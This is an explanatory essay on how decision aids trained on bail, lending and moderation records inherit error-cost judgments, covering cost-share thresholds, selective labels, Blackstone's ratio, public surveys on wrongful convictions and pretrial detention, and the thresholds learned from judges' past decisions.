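# What decision aids learn from human judgments: contested error costs and missing outcomes

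## Decisions, outcomes and the cost of mistakes

A decision aid is a statistical model that turns the recorded facts of a case into a score or recommendation, which a person then follows or overrides. Courts, lenders and online platforms train these aids on records of past human decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that more than 60% of the US population lives where courts use risk assessment tools in pretrial decisions. Any such decision can be too harsh or too lenient, and people disagree about which mistake is worse and by how much. A model's recommendations reflect some balance between the two mistakes, whether or not anybody chose it.

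The bail hearing is the main example in this literature. Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home until the trial or stays in jail. The judge has to forecast whether the defendant, if released, would fail to return to court or (in most US states) commit another crime, not decide whether they are guilty. A loan officer similarly grants or refuses credit based on a forecast of whether the applicant will repay. A content moderator removes a post or leaves it up depending on whether it breaks the platform's rules, and Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes software that learns from each such human decision. Detaining the defendant, refusing the loan and removing the post all go against the person affected, and the general term for such an option is adverse action.

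### What a record holds

A court's record of a past bail case may contain the case characteristics, the decision and the outcome. The characteristics are what was on file at the hearing: the charge, the defendant's age, prior convictions and earlier missed court dates. The decision is what the judge did, and the outcome is what the defendant did afterwards, such as coming to court or not. It matters whether a model learns to predict the decision or the outcome, because a model that predicts decisions is predicting the judge's behaviour rather than the defendant's.

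The recorded characteristics also leave out some of the information the judge had. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the central study of bail data, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) point out that the judge sees the defendant's demeanour and clothing, usually the clothes worn at the arrest. Their data included details of only the most serious charge against each defendant, while the judge had details of every charge. So a model can give a different probability from the judge's in the same case, even if it weighs each kind of mistake exactly as the judge does.

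### Two ways to be wrong

Calling a decision a mistake requires a standard for the correct decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) bases its standard on whether the defendant would appear in court if released. Adverse action is warranted if the defendant would fail to appear, and unwarranted otherwise. Each case then falls into one of four combinations, depending on whether adverse action was warranted and whether the judge took it.

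| | Would appear if released | Would fail to appear if released |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge releases** | True negative (correct) | False negative (mistake) |
| **Judge detains** | False positive (mistake) | True positive (correct) |

"Positive" here means adverse action. A false positive is an adverse action against someone who did not warrant it, such as jailing a defendant who would have come to court, refusing a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it, or deleting a post that broke no rule. A false negative is a failure to take adverse action where it was warranted. The definition matters because a lender who called approval the "positive" result would swap the two terms, which would reverse every statement about error costs.

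One weakness of the standard, which Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge, is that it is based only on what would happen after release and ignores what would happen after the adverse action. In their data from Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge chooses between cash bail and release on a signature, and some defendants pay the cash and go free. If the judge sets cash bail for a defendant who would miss court either way, the case counts as a true positive, although the bail did not change the outcome. The problem mostly disappears when the adverse action is detention, since a person in jail cannot skip a hearing.

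### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a judge thinks the defendant would fail to appear with probability p. A false positive costs F, a false negative (a miss) costs M, and for now we assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

If the judge detains, the decision is a mistake only if the defendant would have appeared, which has probability 1 − p. The expected cost of detaining is therefore (1 − p) × F. If the judge releases, the decision is a mistake only if the defendant fails to appear, so the expected cost is p × M. Detaining is worthwhile when releasing would cost at least as much:

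p × M ≥ (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) ≥ F, and dividing by F + M gives

p ≥ F / (F + M)

The fraction on the right is the cost share, c, which is the cost of a false positive divided by the summed costs of a false positive and a false negative. A decision maker takes adverse action when the probability is at or above their decision threshold. If they minimise expected cost, that threshold equals c. This is an old result in decision theory. Elkan (2001) set it out for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and Laidlaw and Russell (2021) start from it in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, where they try to infer c from decisions.

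People more often use a cost ratio, which is how many times worse a false positive is than a false negative. A ratio of r to 1 gives c = r / (r + 1).

| Cost ratio (false positive : false negative) | Cost share c | Detain when failure to appear is |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.5 | at least as likely as not |
| 10:1 | 10/11 ≈ 0.909 | about 91% likely or more |
| 1:10 | 1/11 ≈ 0.091 | about 9% likely or more |

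The 10:1 row is a common reading of the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The 1:1 row is the default in software. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms aim to maximize accuracy, which counts every mistake equally, so they implicitly use a threshold of 0.5.

### Why one number is enough

The rule depends only on the ratio of F to M, so it stays the same if both double or are converted from dollars to euros. This is also true, though less obviously, when correct decisions have costs, as they do in bail. Kleinberg and colleagues put the cost of jailing one person at around $30,000 a year. Jail also takes away the defendant's freedom, burdens the family, raises the chance of a guilty finding and reduces later employment. It has these effects whether or not the detention was warranted.

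The full cost table then has four entries, one for each combination. Laidlaw and Russell prove that any such table leads to the same decisions as a table with zeros for the correct decisions, c for a false positive and 1 − c for a false negative, where

c = (FP − TN) / [(FP − TN) + (FN − TP)]

and each pair of letters stands for the cost in that cell. The proof needs a mistake to be worse than the correct decision in the same situation, which is hardly controversial. In words, the cost of a false positive has to be its extra cost over having released the same person, and the cost of a false negative its extra cost over having detained the same person.

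Suppose that jailing anyone costs 4 units and a missed court date costs 10. Because a warranted detention also costs 4, a false negative is only 6 units worse than detention, and c is 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.4. Comparing the two decisions directly gives the same threshold, since jail always costs 4, release costs 10 × p on average, and these are equal at p = 0.4. An easy mistake is to take the costs of the two errors straight from the table, which gives 4 / (4 + 10), or about 0.29.

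Two quite different tables can also have the same c. Elkan discusses a dataset of German loan applicants that came with a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for approving a bad one and 0 for correct decisions. He objects that these costs are incoherent. A refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged whatever the applicant would have done, so both entries for refusal must be equal, and the missing profit belongs in the table as a gain on good loans. He is right, and the two tables give the bank different totals, but they lead to the same decisions. In both, wrongly refusing a customer is 1 unit worse than approving them and wrongly approving one is 5 units worse than refusing them, so c is 1/6.

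Each table gives one number, but that number can differ from case to case. Another of Elkan's examples is a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card transaction. Refusing a legitimate transaction costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one brings a benefit of $20. Approving a legitimate transaction earns 2% of its value, while approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. These figures give a c of about 0.40 for a $10 purchase and about 0.04 for a $1,000 purchase. The bank's values are the same in both cases, but c is lower for the larger purchase because more money is at stake. A judge might likewise hold one cost share for a shoplifting charge and another for an armed robbery, which will matter for anyone trying to infer the judge's values from a mix of cases.

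### Outcomes that nobody sees

The derivation treats p as known. Estimating p, or checking how often a judge was wrong, requires outcomes, and past decisions determine which outcomes exist. Data have selective labels when the outcome is visible only for cases that a past decision let through. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by the same five researchers as the bail study. In their example, whether a defendant fails to return to court is observable only if the judge released that defendant. In the four-way table, the release row can therefore be divided into correct decisions and mistakes, but only the total is known for the detention row. Released defendants are also not a random sample of all defendants, so a model trained on them alone may be biased. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes having the same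 problem as a graduate student consulting for a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed whether the model was right to reject applicants the loan officers had approved, but there were no such records for applicants the model would have approved and the officers had refused.

False positives are the errors that go unobserved. In lending, they mostly hurt the applicant, while false negatives hurt the lender's accounts, as D'Amour observes. A lender that sets c based on its own accounts and checks it against its own records has little reason to notice the harm to applicants it rejects.

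### The New York City bail data

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from one dataset. Kleinberg and colleagues obtained records of all arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, which covered 1,460,462 cases. They removed cases in which no judge had to make a release decision, such as those where the police issued a ticket with a court date or the case ended at the first hearing. Of the remaining 758,027 defendants, 73.6% were released before their cases ended. Among those released, 15.2% failed to appear in court, 25.8% were rearrested for any crime, and 3.7% were rearrested for a violent crime.

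New York judges can release a defendant outright, refuse release, or set an amount of money the defendant must post to get out. The study reduces these options to a choice between release and detention. A local non-profit also gave the judges a recommendation based on a six-item checklist, which included whether the defendant had a phone, a local address and someone coming to court in support. A simple decision aid therefore already had some influence on the human decisions in the data.

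New York's law makes the state attractive for research. Most states ask judges to consider both flight risk and danger to the public. The New York statute in force at the time, which Justia's *Application for recognizance or bail; rules of law and criteria controlling determination* (2010) reproduces, directed courts to consider the control "necessary to secure his court attendance" and listed factors to take into account, including employment, family ties, criminal record, past attendance at court and the strength of the evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues read this as a rule that only flight risk counts, so failure to appear is the outcome that would justify detention. They take seriously the concern that judges may still have considered danger to the public.

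The rule has remained through several rounds of reform. Fanelli (2026), in *Bail reform remains major issue in NY governor's race*, reports that New York still does not let judges weigh a defendant's danger to the community, unlike federal courts and nearly all other states. The campaign he describes is an argument about error costs, but it focuses on only one kind of error. Opponents of the bail law point to a man who was out on bail, had skipped his sentencing on drug charges, and was later convicted of murder after a deadly robbery in Rochester. His release was a false negative even by New York's narrow standard, because he missed a court date, and there is police video of the chase. Nobody can point to a defendant who was jailed but would have come to court, because nobody knows which defendants would have.

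Applying the thresholds from the earlier table to the New York figures shows how much depends on c. The model that Kleinberg and colleagues trained put the riskiest 1% of defendants at a 62.6% risk of failing to appear. A judge who trusted those predictions and held a 10:1 cost ratio would release even a typical member of that group and jail almost nobody. A judge with a 1:10 ratio would detain anyone above 9.1%, well below the average failure rate among the people the real judges released. The real judges detained 26.4%, which suggests a ratio somewhere in between, but the detention rate alone is not enough to determine it, since a judge may jail many people by using a low threshold or by overestimating the risk.

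The same ambiguity affects decision aids. In Dane County, a fixed formula produces the recommendation by combining three risk scores with other inputs, including the jurisdiction's tolerance for misbehaviour. By Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, in the 943 hearings where the judge did not see the recommendation, the formula recommended cash bail in 36.5% of cases and the judge imposed it in 25.2%. The formula was harsher than the judge because it used a lower threshold, estimated risk differently, or both. Somebody wrote the tolerance into this formula and could be asked about it, but a model trained on past cases may contain no explicit tolerance. It may then be unclear whether the model reflects the cost share of the judges in its training data or that of the people who built it, and whether anyone can find out.

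## Blackstone's ratio and the dispute over it

People who want a ready-made number for the cost of errors usually turn to Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Judges quote the line and law schools teach it. The terms already introduced apply fairly easily to a criminal trial, with conviction as the adverse action.

Nobody seems to have derived Blackstone's figure of ten. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997) collects the rival figures. The philosopher Maimonides chose a thousand in the twelfth century, the English chief justice John Fortescue twenty in 1471, the judge Matthew Hale five in the seventeenth century, and Benjamin Franklin a hundred. Fortescue, Hale and Maimonides were writing about executions, while Blackstone wrote about suffering in general. Bismarck reportedly would have let ten innocent men suffer to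 catch one guilty man.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought the rising ratios were ridiculous. He wrote that public applause had been "set up to auction", with one writer bidding ten guilty men, the next a hundred and another a thousand, until some held that no court should convict without absolute certainty. Since no court has absolute certainty, that standard would mean punishing nobody. Bentham objected to people who choose a number for how humane it sounds and ignore the impunity it gives to criminals. His objection is compatible with some preference for protecting the innocent.

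### Three ways to read ten to one

"Ten to one" could mean three things. As an error ratio, it means that a court wrongly acquits ten people for every one it wrongly convicts. As a cost ratio, it means that one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals. As a standard of proof, it means that a juror should convict only when guilt is at least 91% likely.

Blackstone's wording fits the cost ratio best, because "better that" compares how bad two outcomes are rather than how often they will happen. Strictly speaking, it gives only a minimum ratio, since someone who would rather see ten guilty people escape than one innocent person suffer might feel the same way about fifty.

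The 91% is the decision threshold of a juror with a 10:1 cost ratio. In *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, DeKay (1996) argues that a 91% threshold need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, though he does not dispute thresholds of this kind. The number of errors also depends on how well juries can tell guilty defendants from innocent ones and on what share of defendants are guilty, so the same threshold can lead to any error ratio.

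In a hypothetical example, several courts each try 1,000 defendants, accurately estimate each defendant's probability of guilt, and convict when it is at least 91%. In court A, 600 defendants are 98% likely to be guilty and 400 are 60% likely. The court convicts the 600, including 12 innocent people, and frees the 400, including 240 guilty people. The other courts apply the same rule to different defendants.

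| | 600 defendants, likelihood of guilt | 400 defendants, likelihood of guilt | Innocent convicted | Guilty freed | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 98% | 60% | 12 | 240 | 20:1 |
| Court B | 95% | 30% | 30 | 120 | 4:1 |
| Court C | 92% | 5% | 48 | 20 | about 0.4:1 |

All three courts have the same values and standard of proof. An observer who inferred their values from their error counts would conclude that court A cares five times as much about the innocent as court B, and that court C would rather convict an innocent person than free a guilty one.

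Suppose courts A and B both aimed for ten wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction. Court A frees too many guilty people for each innocent person it convicts, so it would have to convict about 26 people from its weaker group, each with a 40% chance of being innocent. Court B would have to acquit about 124 people who are each 95% likely to be guilty, while convicting others on equally strong evidence. Both changes increase the total cost of errors, even when a wrongful conviction counts ten times as much as a wrongful acquittal. This is why DeKay blames the wish for a particular error ratio, not probability thresholds.

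American judges have mostly avoided the confusion. In a 1970 opinion in *In re Winship*, Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court wrote that the choice of a standard of proof should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two errors, which is the cost reading. Critics accused him of aiming for a particular balance of error counts, but DeKay defends him, noting that Harlan claimed only that a lower standard would free fewer guilty people and convict more innocent ones, which is true. Academics still make the mistake. Uhl (2023) writes in *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person Go Free* that a court convicting with at least 90% certainty would ideally produce results in line with the 10:1 rule, but Courts A, B and C all meet that standard without producing such results.

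### Is a wrongful conviction really worse?

The usual defence of Blackstone's ratio is that a wrongful conviction does more harm than a wrongful acquittal. Uhl reviews several versions of this defence. One compares the suffering of a wrongly punished person with the annoyance of people who see an offender go free. Another, from Halvorsen (2004), is that the state itself inflicts the suffering when a court convicts an innocent person, but only fails to prevent harm when a court acquits someone who offends again. Similarly, the law treats a passer-by who lets a stranger drown more leniently than someone who pushes the stranger in, although the stranger dies in both cases. Halvorsen's argument supports a cost ratio above 1:1 but doesn't establish how far above, and somebody who cares only about outcomes will reject it.

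The law professor Brandon Garrett points out in the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* that if the crime really happened, convicting the wrong person also leaves the guilty person free. A false positive therefore seems to include a false negative. This adds less to the cost ratio than one might expect, because acquitting the same innocent person doesn't catch the real offender either. The wrongful conviction only adds the lost chance that the police would have kept looking.

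Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, argues that the comparison is too narrow. Even if one false conviction is ten times worse than one false acquittal, he doesn't think it follows that courts should lean heavily towards acquittal, because a rule applied in every trial changes how everybody else behaves.

One of Epps's examples is sentencing. Legislators can deter crime by making conviction more likely or punishment harsher. If they want the average burglar to expect one year in prison and courts convict half of all burglars, the sentence has to be two years. If a stricter standard of proof cuts that share to a quarter, the sentence has to be four. The stricter standard might also halve the number of innocent people convicted of burglary, but each would serve twice as long. If legislators leave the sentence alone, burglary could become more common. More crime leads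 to more arrests and trials, so the number of false convictions could rise even while the rate falls. Epps also suspects that voters who believe the innocent are safe have little reason to care how the system treats defendants.

Joel Johnson, one of Epps's critics, accepted the method but thought the accounting was one-sided, since many of the forces Epps described would push towards harshness under any standard of proof. John Bronsteen and Jonathan Masur pointed to happiness research suggesting that a conviction affects a person's wellbeing much more than the length of the sentence does. If so, halving the number of innocent people convicted in the burglary example is a clear gain, even if sentences double. Laura Appleman objected that a criminal trial sets an individual against the state, that only a criminal conviction can deprive somebody of liberty or life, and that abandoning Blackstone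 would hurt already marginalised people.

Epps answered his critics in *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle* (2016). To Bronsteen and Masur he replied that the stigma of conviction isn't constant, since people look down on ex-prisoners partly because they trust the courts not to convict the innocent. To Appleman he replied that severe punishment doesn't settle the matter, because a state can choose between punishing a few people harshly and more people leniently. He also cited the economist Louis Kaplow, who notes that severity makes wrongful acquittals more troublesome too, and that multiplying both harms by the same factor doesn't change their relative weight. But Epps conceded that he had not shown that Blackstone's principle hurts innocent defendants overall, and he called the parts of his article that suggested otherwise a mistake of tone and framing.

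It is hard to dispute the more modest claim he kept, that intuitions about a single case are not enough to design a system. The threshold rule treats the costs of errors and the supply of cases as fixed, but moving the threshold may change both. Nobody in the exchange estimated the size of these effects, so they are a reason for caution more than for picking a different number. They probably matter more for decision aids than for jurors, because one juror has no noticeable effect on the crime rate, while an agency that moves the cutoff in a tool used at every hearing might.

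The philosopher Larry Laudan, writing with Ronald Allen in 2008, started from the victims of people whom courts wrongly acquit. According to Uhl, they pointed out that guilty people who go free can offend again. They doubted that people would still call wrongful convictions far worse if they personally had to bear the consequences of a wrongful acquittal. A citizen who might suffer either error has a reason to compare the two risks.

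The result of that comparison depends on which risks it includes. If one in five of the guilty people freed by court A goes on to commit a serious crime that prison would have prevented, there will be 48 crime victims. They outnumber the 12 people wrongly convicted under the court's 91% threshold, but preventing those crimes would require convicting the whole 60% group, which would imprison another 160 innocent people. A citizen who didn't know which of these people they would be should accept that change only if being the victim of such a crime is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a wrongful conviction. So Laudan is right that the victims belong in the calculation, but including them can still justify a high threshold. His approach also ignores Halvorsen's distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it, which some people will see as its main defect.

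In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe objected to giving jurors any numerical threshold for conviction. He argued that openly stating one would show that the legal system is willing to punish people whose guilt it doubts. He also argued that a trial expresses how a society regards the accused, and that publishing an error rate would damage this function. Jurors accept some risk of convicting the innocent whether or not anyone writes it down, but Tribe could grant this and still think that stating the figure does harm.

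Tribe also made the technical objection that the cost of an error may depend on how strong the evidence was. Convicting an innocent person who looked guilty to everyone may do less damage than convicting one with hardly any evidence against them. (The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen had said something similar about Blackstone's maxim: "something depends on the way in which the innocent man came to be suspected.") Tribe argued that if the costs change with the probability of guilt p, the threshold rule could give two different thresholds.

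DeKay shows that it can't, at least if the costs change in a straight line. Let F be the cost of convicting an innocent person when p is 0, falling by an amount a as p rises to 1. Let M be the cost of acquitting a guilty person when p is 1, falling by an amount b as p drops to 0. A juror should convict when

[(M − b) + b × p] × p > (F − a × p) × (1 − p)

Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic in p that equals −F when p is 0 and M when p is 1. It goes from negative to positive, and a parabola turns only once, so it crosses zero exactly once between 0 and 1, giving a single threshold. If a and b are equal, the squared terms cancel and the threshold is F / (F + M), as before.

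The two agree on a more practical matter. Tribe thought that if anyone weighed error costs, it should be lawmakers setting one standard for all trials, not jurors case by case. A decision aid that recommends detention or release has a cutoff in its code, so its builders can't preserve the vagueness that Tribe wanted for juries.

### What the public thinks

If experts can't agree on a number, another option is to ask the public, in whose name the courts act, and researchers have done so many times. The most common question, which the International Social Survey Programme has asked in dozens of countries, begins "All systems of justice make mistakes, but which do you think is worse". Respondents can choose convicting an innocent person, letting a guilty person go free, or "can't choose". *Citizen attitudes toward errors in criminal justice* (Xiong, Greenleaf and Goldschmidt, 2017) reanalysed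 four surveys that used this question, and Uhl analysed a later German one.

| Survey | Respondents | Convicting the innocent is worse | Freeing the guilty is worse | Can't choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 countries, 2006 | 48,641 | 62% | 25% | 12% |
| United States, 2006 | 1,518 | 68% | 28% | 3% |
| Britain, 2006 | 932 | 51% | 29% | 18% |
| China, 2005 | 10,372 | 44% | 42% | 13% |
| Germany, 2016 | 1,674 | 65% | 21% | 14% |

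Xiong and colleagues complain that earlier researchers exaggerated support for Blackstone by dropping undecided respondents. Leaving them out raises the British figure from 51% to 64%. The complaint is fair, but Xiong and colleagues count the undecided as disagreeing that wrongful convictions are worse, which understates support. In every row of the table, more people thought it worse to convict the innocent than to free the guilty, though the margin in China was small. Their evidence of a decline is stronger. According to Uhl's summary of their results, the share who thought it worse to convict the innocent fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points between 1985 and 2006, with the sharpest drop in Britain.

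Garrett and Mitchell's *Error Aversions and Due Process* (2023) reports a very different result. In national surveys of more than 12,000 Americans, most people rated convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one as equally bad. The Wilson Center puts the share at 63%, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. When the researchers named specific crimes, from rape to misdemeanour drunk driving, at least half the respondents still gave that answer.

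The wording of the answers probably explains much of the gap. Of Garrett and Mitchell's respondents, 63% chose "equally bad", while only 3% of Americans chose "can't choose" in 2006. The two answers are close in meaning, but "equally bad" sounds like a considered position and "can't choose" sounds like a failure to have one. The Cato Institute's *Blackstone's Ratio* describes a survey of Americans that offered no middle answer. In it, 60% said it would be worse to have 20,000 innocent people in prison, and 40% said it would be worse to have 20,000 guilty people outside it.

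The "equal" answers are associated with behaviour, though, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as an artefact. The Wilson Center reports that mock jurors who rated the errors equal, or thought false acquittals worse, were more likely to convict. In a newer study, the team gave a nationally representative sample a burglary trial to read, and in one version the defence lawyer reminded the jury of Blackstone's ratio. So far the reminder hasn't shifted the jurors who were already inclined to convict.

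None of these questions produces a value of c, which is a bigger problem for anyone who needs one. Answering that it's worse to convict the innocent only means that c is above 0.5, which fits a ratio of 1.1:1 as well as 100:1. Taken literally, "equally bad" means a threshold of 50%, the same as in a civil lawsuit, and it's doubtful that 63% of Americans want that for criminal trials.

A few researchers have asked people directly what ratio they would accept. In a 1991 study by Sommer and colleagues, described by Xiong and colleagues, 256 students said how many guilty people they would release to save one innocent person from conviction. The median was below ten for murder and above forty for embezzlement. A later Dutch experiment also found lower ratios for more serious crimes. This conflicts with the common idea that the accused need extra protection in serious cases, but it makes sense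 if people think that, as crimes become more serious, the harm from freeing the guilty grows faster than the harm from longer wrongful sentences. It also means that one standard of proof for all crimes doesn't match how most people weigh the two errors. Xiong and colleagues object that the question presupposes that convicting the innocent is worse, so respondents who disagree have no sensible way to answer it.

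Uhl also looked at how answers differed between groups in Germany. Among people with the Abitur, the exam that qualifies students for university, 14% thought freeing the guilty was worse than convicting the innocent, compared with 24% of everyone else. People who believed that laws should be obeyed without exception were more likely to accept convicting the innocent, which is surprising because the law forbids it. Income, gender and citizenship made no significant difference, and the full model explained little of the variation. In American data, *Preferences for Criminal Justice Error Types* finds effects of gender, race and concern about crime, as one would expect if people partly consider which error is more likely to affect them.

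Scurich (2015) tested this more directly, and in effect tested Allen and Laudan's doubt. He asked 568 American adults, recruited online, whether wrongful convictions or wrongful acquittals were worse as a matter of policy, and then which they would rather suffer themselves. The idea comes from John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their position in society. The share who thought wrongful convictions worse fell from 85% on the first question to 75% on the second. According to the abstract in the American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015), over a quarter of participants switched sides.

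People must have switched in both directions. A net fall of 10 points with about 26% switching means that roughly 18% turned against Blackstone and 8% towards him. Only 15% had been against him at the start, so about half of that group changed their minds too. Either the two questions measure different things or many people don't have a settled view. Uhl adds that the personal choice was between a day in prison and a physical assault, which seems arbitrary. Many guilty people who go free never attack anyone, and a wrongful conviction usually leads to more than a day in prison.

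### From the courtroom to the bail hearing

Even if everyone agreed on a ratio for convictions, it couldn't simply be applied to bail. In Blackstone's maxim, "innocent" means that the defendant didn't commit the crime. At a bail hearing the law presumes that everybody is innocent, and a false positive means jailing someone who would have come to court or stayed out of trouble. Guilt doesn't determine who those people are, since an innocent person might panic and miss a court date while a guilty one might turn up every time.

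The harms to be weighed are also different in pretrial detention. Most people don't count a guilty person's punishment as a reason against conviction, because they think it's deserved. Pretrial detention officially isn't punishment, so the harm to the detainee counts even when detention prevents a crime. Forecasts of behaviour are also rarely as certain as proof of a past event can be. A 91% threshold allows many convictions but, on the New York figures, almost no detentions. That may be the right policy, but a maxim about trials can't establish that it is.

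In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed pretrial detention when the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty, but it didn't explain how to weigh them. Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, tried to measure the harms of detention and crime directly by surveying people on how time in jail compares with being the victim of a crime. They chose this method, which they call relative harm valuation, over asking what people would pay to avoid each harm, because the answer would depend on how much money a person has.

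Stevenson described the procedure in *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a University of Virginia School of Law podcast. Respondents first listed the hardships of jail and of being a crime victim, so that both were fresh in their minds. They then made a series of choices, such as between spending a month in jail and being burgled. If someone chose the month, the next question raised it to a year. Finally, they stated how much jail time would be as bad as the crime. The questions were always about the respondent, because Stevenson and Mayson expected people to assume that a stranger facing jail had probably done something bad, and so to care less about the stranger's suffering.

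The median respondent considered a day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. A month's detention is worthwhile only if the chance of an aggravated assault that month, multiplied by the harm of the assault, is at least the harm of the month in jail. Because the median respondent rates the two harms as equal, the chance has to be 100%, so the threshold c is 1.

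A lower probability of harm can justify a shorter detention only if the danger is concentrated in that period. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Mayson and Stevenson give the example of someone with a 50% chance of committing a serious assault within two weeks. Two weeks in jail is about half as bad as the assault, so the expected harm prevented would only equal the harm of detention.

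No existing tool can identify people like that. In a validation study of COMPAS, a widely used risk assessment tool, defendants in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. Courts would have to jail forty of them for a month each to prevent one such offence, and if that offence is a serious assault, the detention does forty times as much harm as it prevents.

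Rearrest figures miss crimes that never lead to an arrest, so the true risk is higher than 2.5%. But even if the police caught only one violent offender in four, the risk would be 10% and the harm would still outweigh the benefit ten to one. The survey also covers only the people directly affected. Crime frightens neighbours and detention hurts families, but Stevenson and Mayson expect such harms on both sides to leave the main result unchanged. They don't address flight risk. Nobody asked the respondents how many days in jail are as bad as a missed court date, the comparison New York's law would need.

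People may also not imagine jail accurately. But nearly a third of the sample reported that they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and another third that they or a loved one had been the victim of a crime, and the medians in both groups were almost identical to the overall ones. Bambauer and Roth (2021) independently developed the same method to judge whether prison sentences are proportionate, and they too found a strong aversion to incarceration. *Choosing Freedom*, an Inquest article by all four researchers, notes one disagreement. Bambauer and Roth found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, while Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference by gender. In Scurich's study, women were more likely than men to prefer a day in prison to an assault. His overall result is also hard to reconcile with Stevenson and Mayson's, since three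 quarters of his participants chose an assault over a single day in prison, while their median respondent would accept up to a month of incarceration to avoid one. Perhaps the two groups pictured very different assaults.

The exact exchange rate is therefore uncertain, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a large factor to justify current practice on these grounds. Stevenson and Mayson think the most likely explanation for that practice is that courts and the public discount the detainee's suffering. They admit that the intuition behind this discount is strong, especially when someone is credibly accused of threatening a particular person, but they find it very hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. On their figures, a judge who trusted the 2.5% estimate could justify jailing the highest COMPAS group for a month only by counting a detainee's suffering at no more than a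 fortieth of a victim's.

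## What a model inherits from each kind of training label

A judge who gives a detainee's suffering a fortieth of the weight of a victim's will jail more people, and the court's files will record those decisions but not the reasons for them. Whether that weighting reaches a decision aid depends on the training label, which is what developers train the model to predict. The label can be judges' past decisions, what defendants did afterwards, or answers that people give specifically for training. The judgment of how bad each error is enters at a different point with each kind of label.

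### Past decisions

Suppose a courthouse assigns bail hearings randomly and equally among three judges. All three correctly estimate each defendant's risk of failing to appear, but they disagree about the costs of errors. The strict judge detains at a risk of 0.2 or more, the middle judge at 0.4 and the lenient judge at 0.6. Each threshold equals a cost share, so their ratios of the cost of a needless detention to the cost of a missed appearance are 1:4, 2:3 and 3:2.

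A developer now trains a model to predict the decision from the case characteristics, but not the judge's identity. Only the strict judge would detain a defendant with a risk of 0.3, so a third of similar defendants in the records were detained, and the model outputs 33% for such a defendant. This output is the share of similar past defendants who were detained, so it depends on which judges decided their cases.

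| Risk of failing to appear | Judges who would detain | Output, equal caseloads | Output, strict judge hears 60% | Output, lenient judge hears 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Strict | 33% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Strict, middle | 67% | 80% | 40% |
| 0.6 or more | All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The obvious rule is to recommend detention when the model's output is above one half, meaning that most past decisions were detentions. With equal caseloads, the recommendations exactly match the middle judge's decisions. The other two judges' thresholds hardly matter. For example, raising the lenient judge's from 0.6 to 0.9 would change no recommendation. But if the strict judge hears 60% of the cases, the threshold for recommending detention becomes 0.2, and if the lenient judge does, it becomes 0.6.

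So the model learns the median threshold, weighted by caseload. Nobody chose that threshold, and a change in the court's roster could shift it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' New York data, the 25 judges with the largest caseloads heard 47.2% of the test cases, so a fairly small group could nearly set the threshold for the whole city if its members agreed.

A developer who believes in a 10:1 cost ratio can't apply it by cutting the output at 91%, because the output is a share of decisions, not a probability of failing to appear. With equal caseloads, a 91% cut gives the lenient judge's threshold of 0.6, which is a 3:2 ratio. No cut can give 10:1, because the model's output is 100% for defendants with risks of both 0.65 and 0.95. All three judges treated those two defendants alike, so their decisions contain no information about the difference.

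The judges in this example estimate risk perfectly, but real judges don't. Suppose all three overestimate the risk of unemployed defendants by 0.1. The middle judge still means to detain at 0.4 but now jails unemployed defendants whose true risk is 0.3. With equal caseloads and a cutoff of one half, the model's threshold is 0.3 for the unemployed and 0.4 for everyone else. It behaves as though a false positive mattered less when the defendant has no job, although none of the judges thinks so. More data won't correct this, because the additional decisions contain the same mistake.

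By contrast, a model can filter out mistakes that vary from day to day. If the middle judge worked alone and overestimated risk as often as they underestimated it, they would jail defendants just above a true risk of 0.4 slightly more than half the time and defendants just below it slightly less than half. Recommending jail only when the judge's predicted probability of jailing the defendant is above one half would then recover the judge's intended threshold without the daily variation.

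Kleinberg and colleagues built a model of this kind, which they call the predicted judge, and found that it outperformed the real judges. Psychologists had been building similar models for decades, a method they called judgmental bootstrapping. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, who proposed using linear models to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind".

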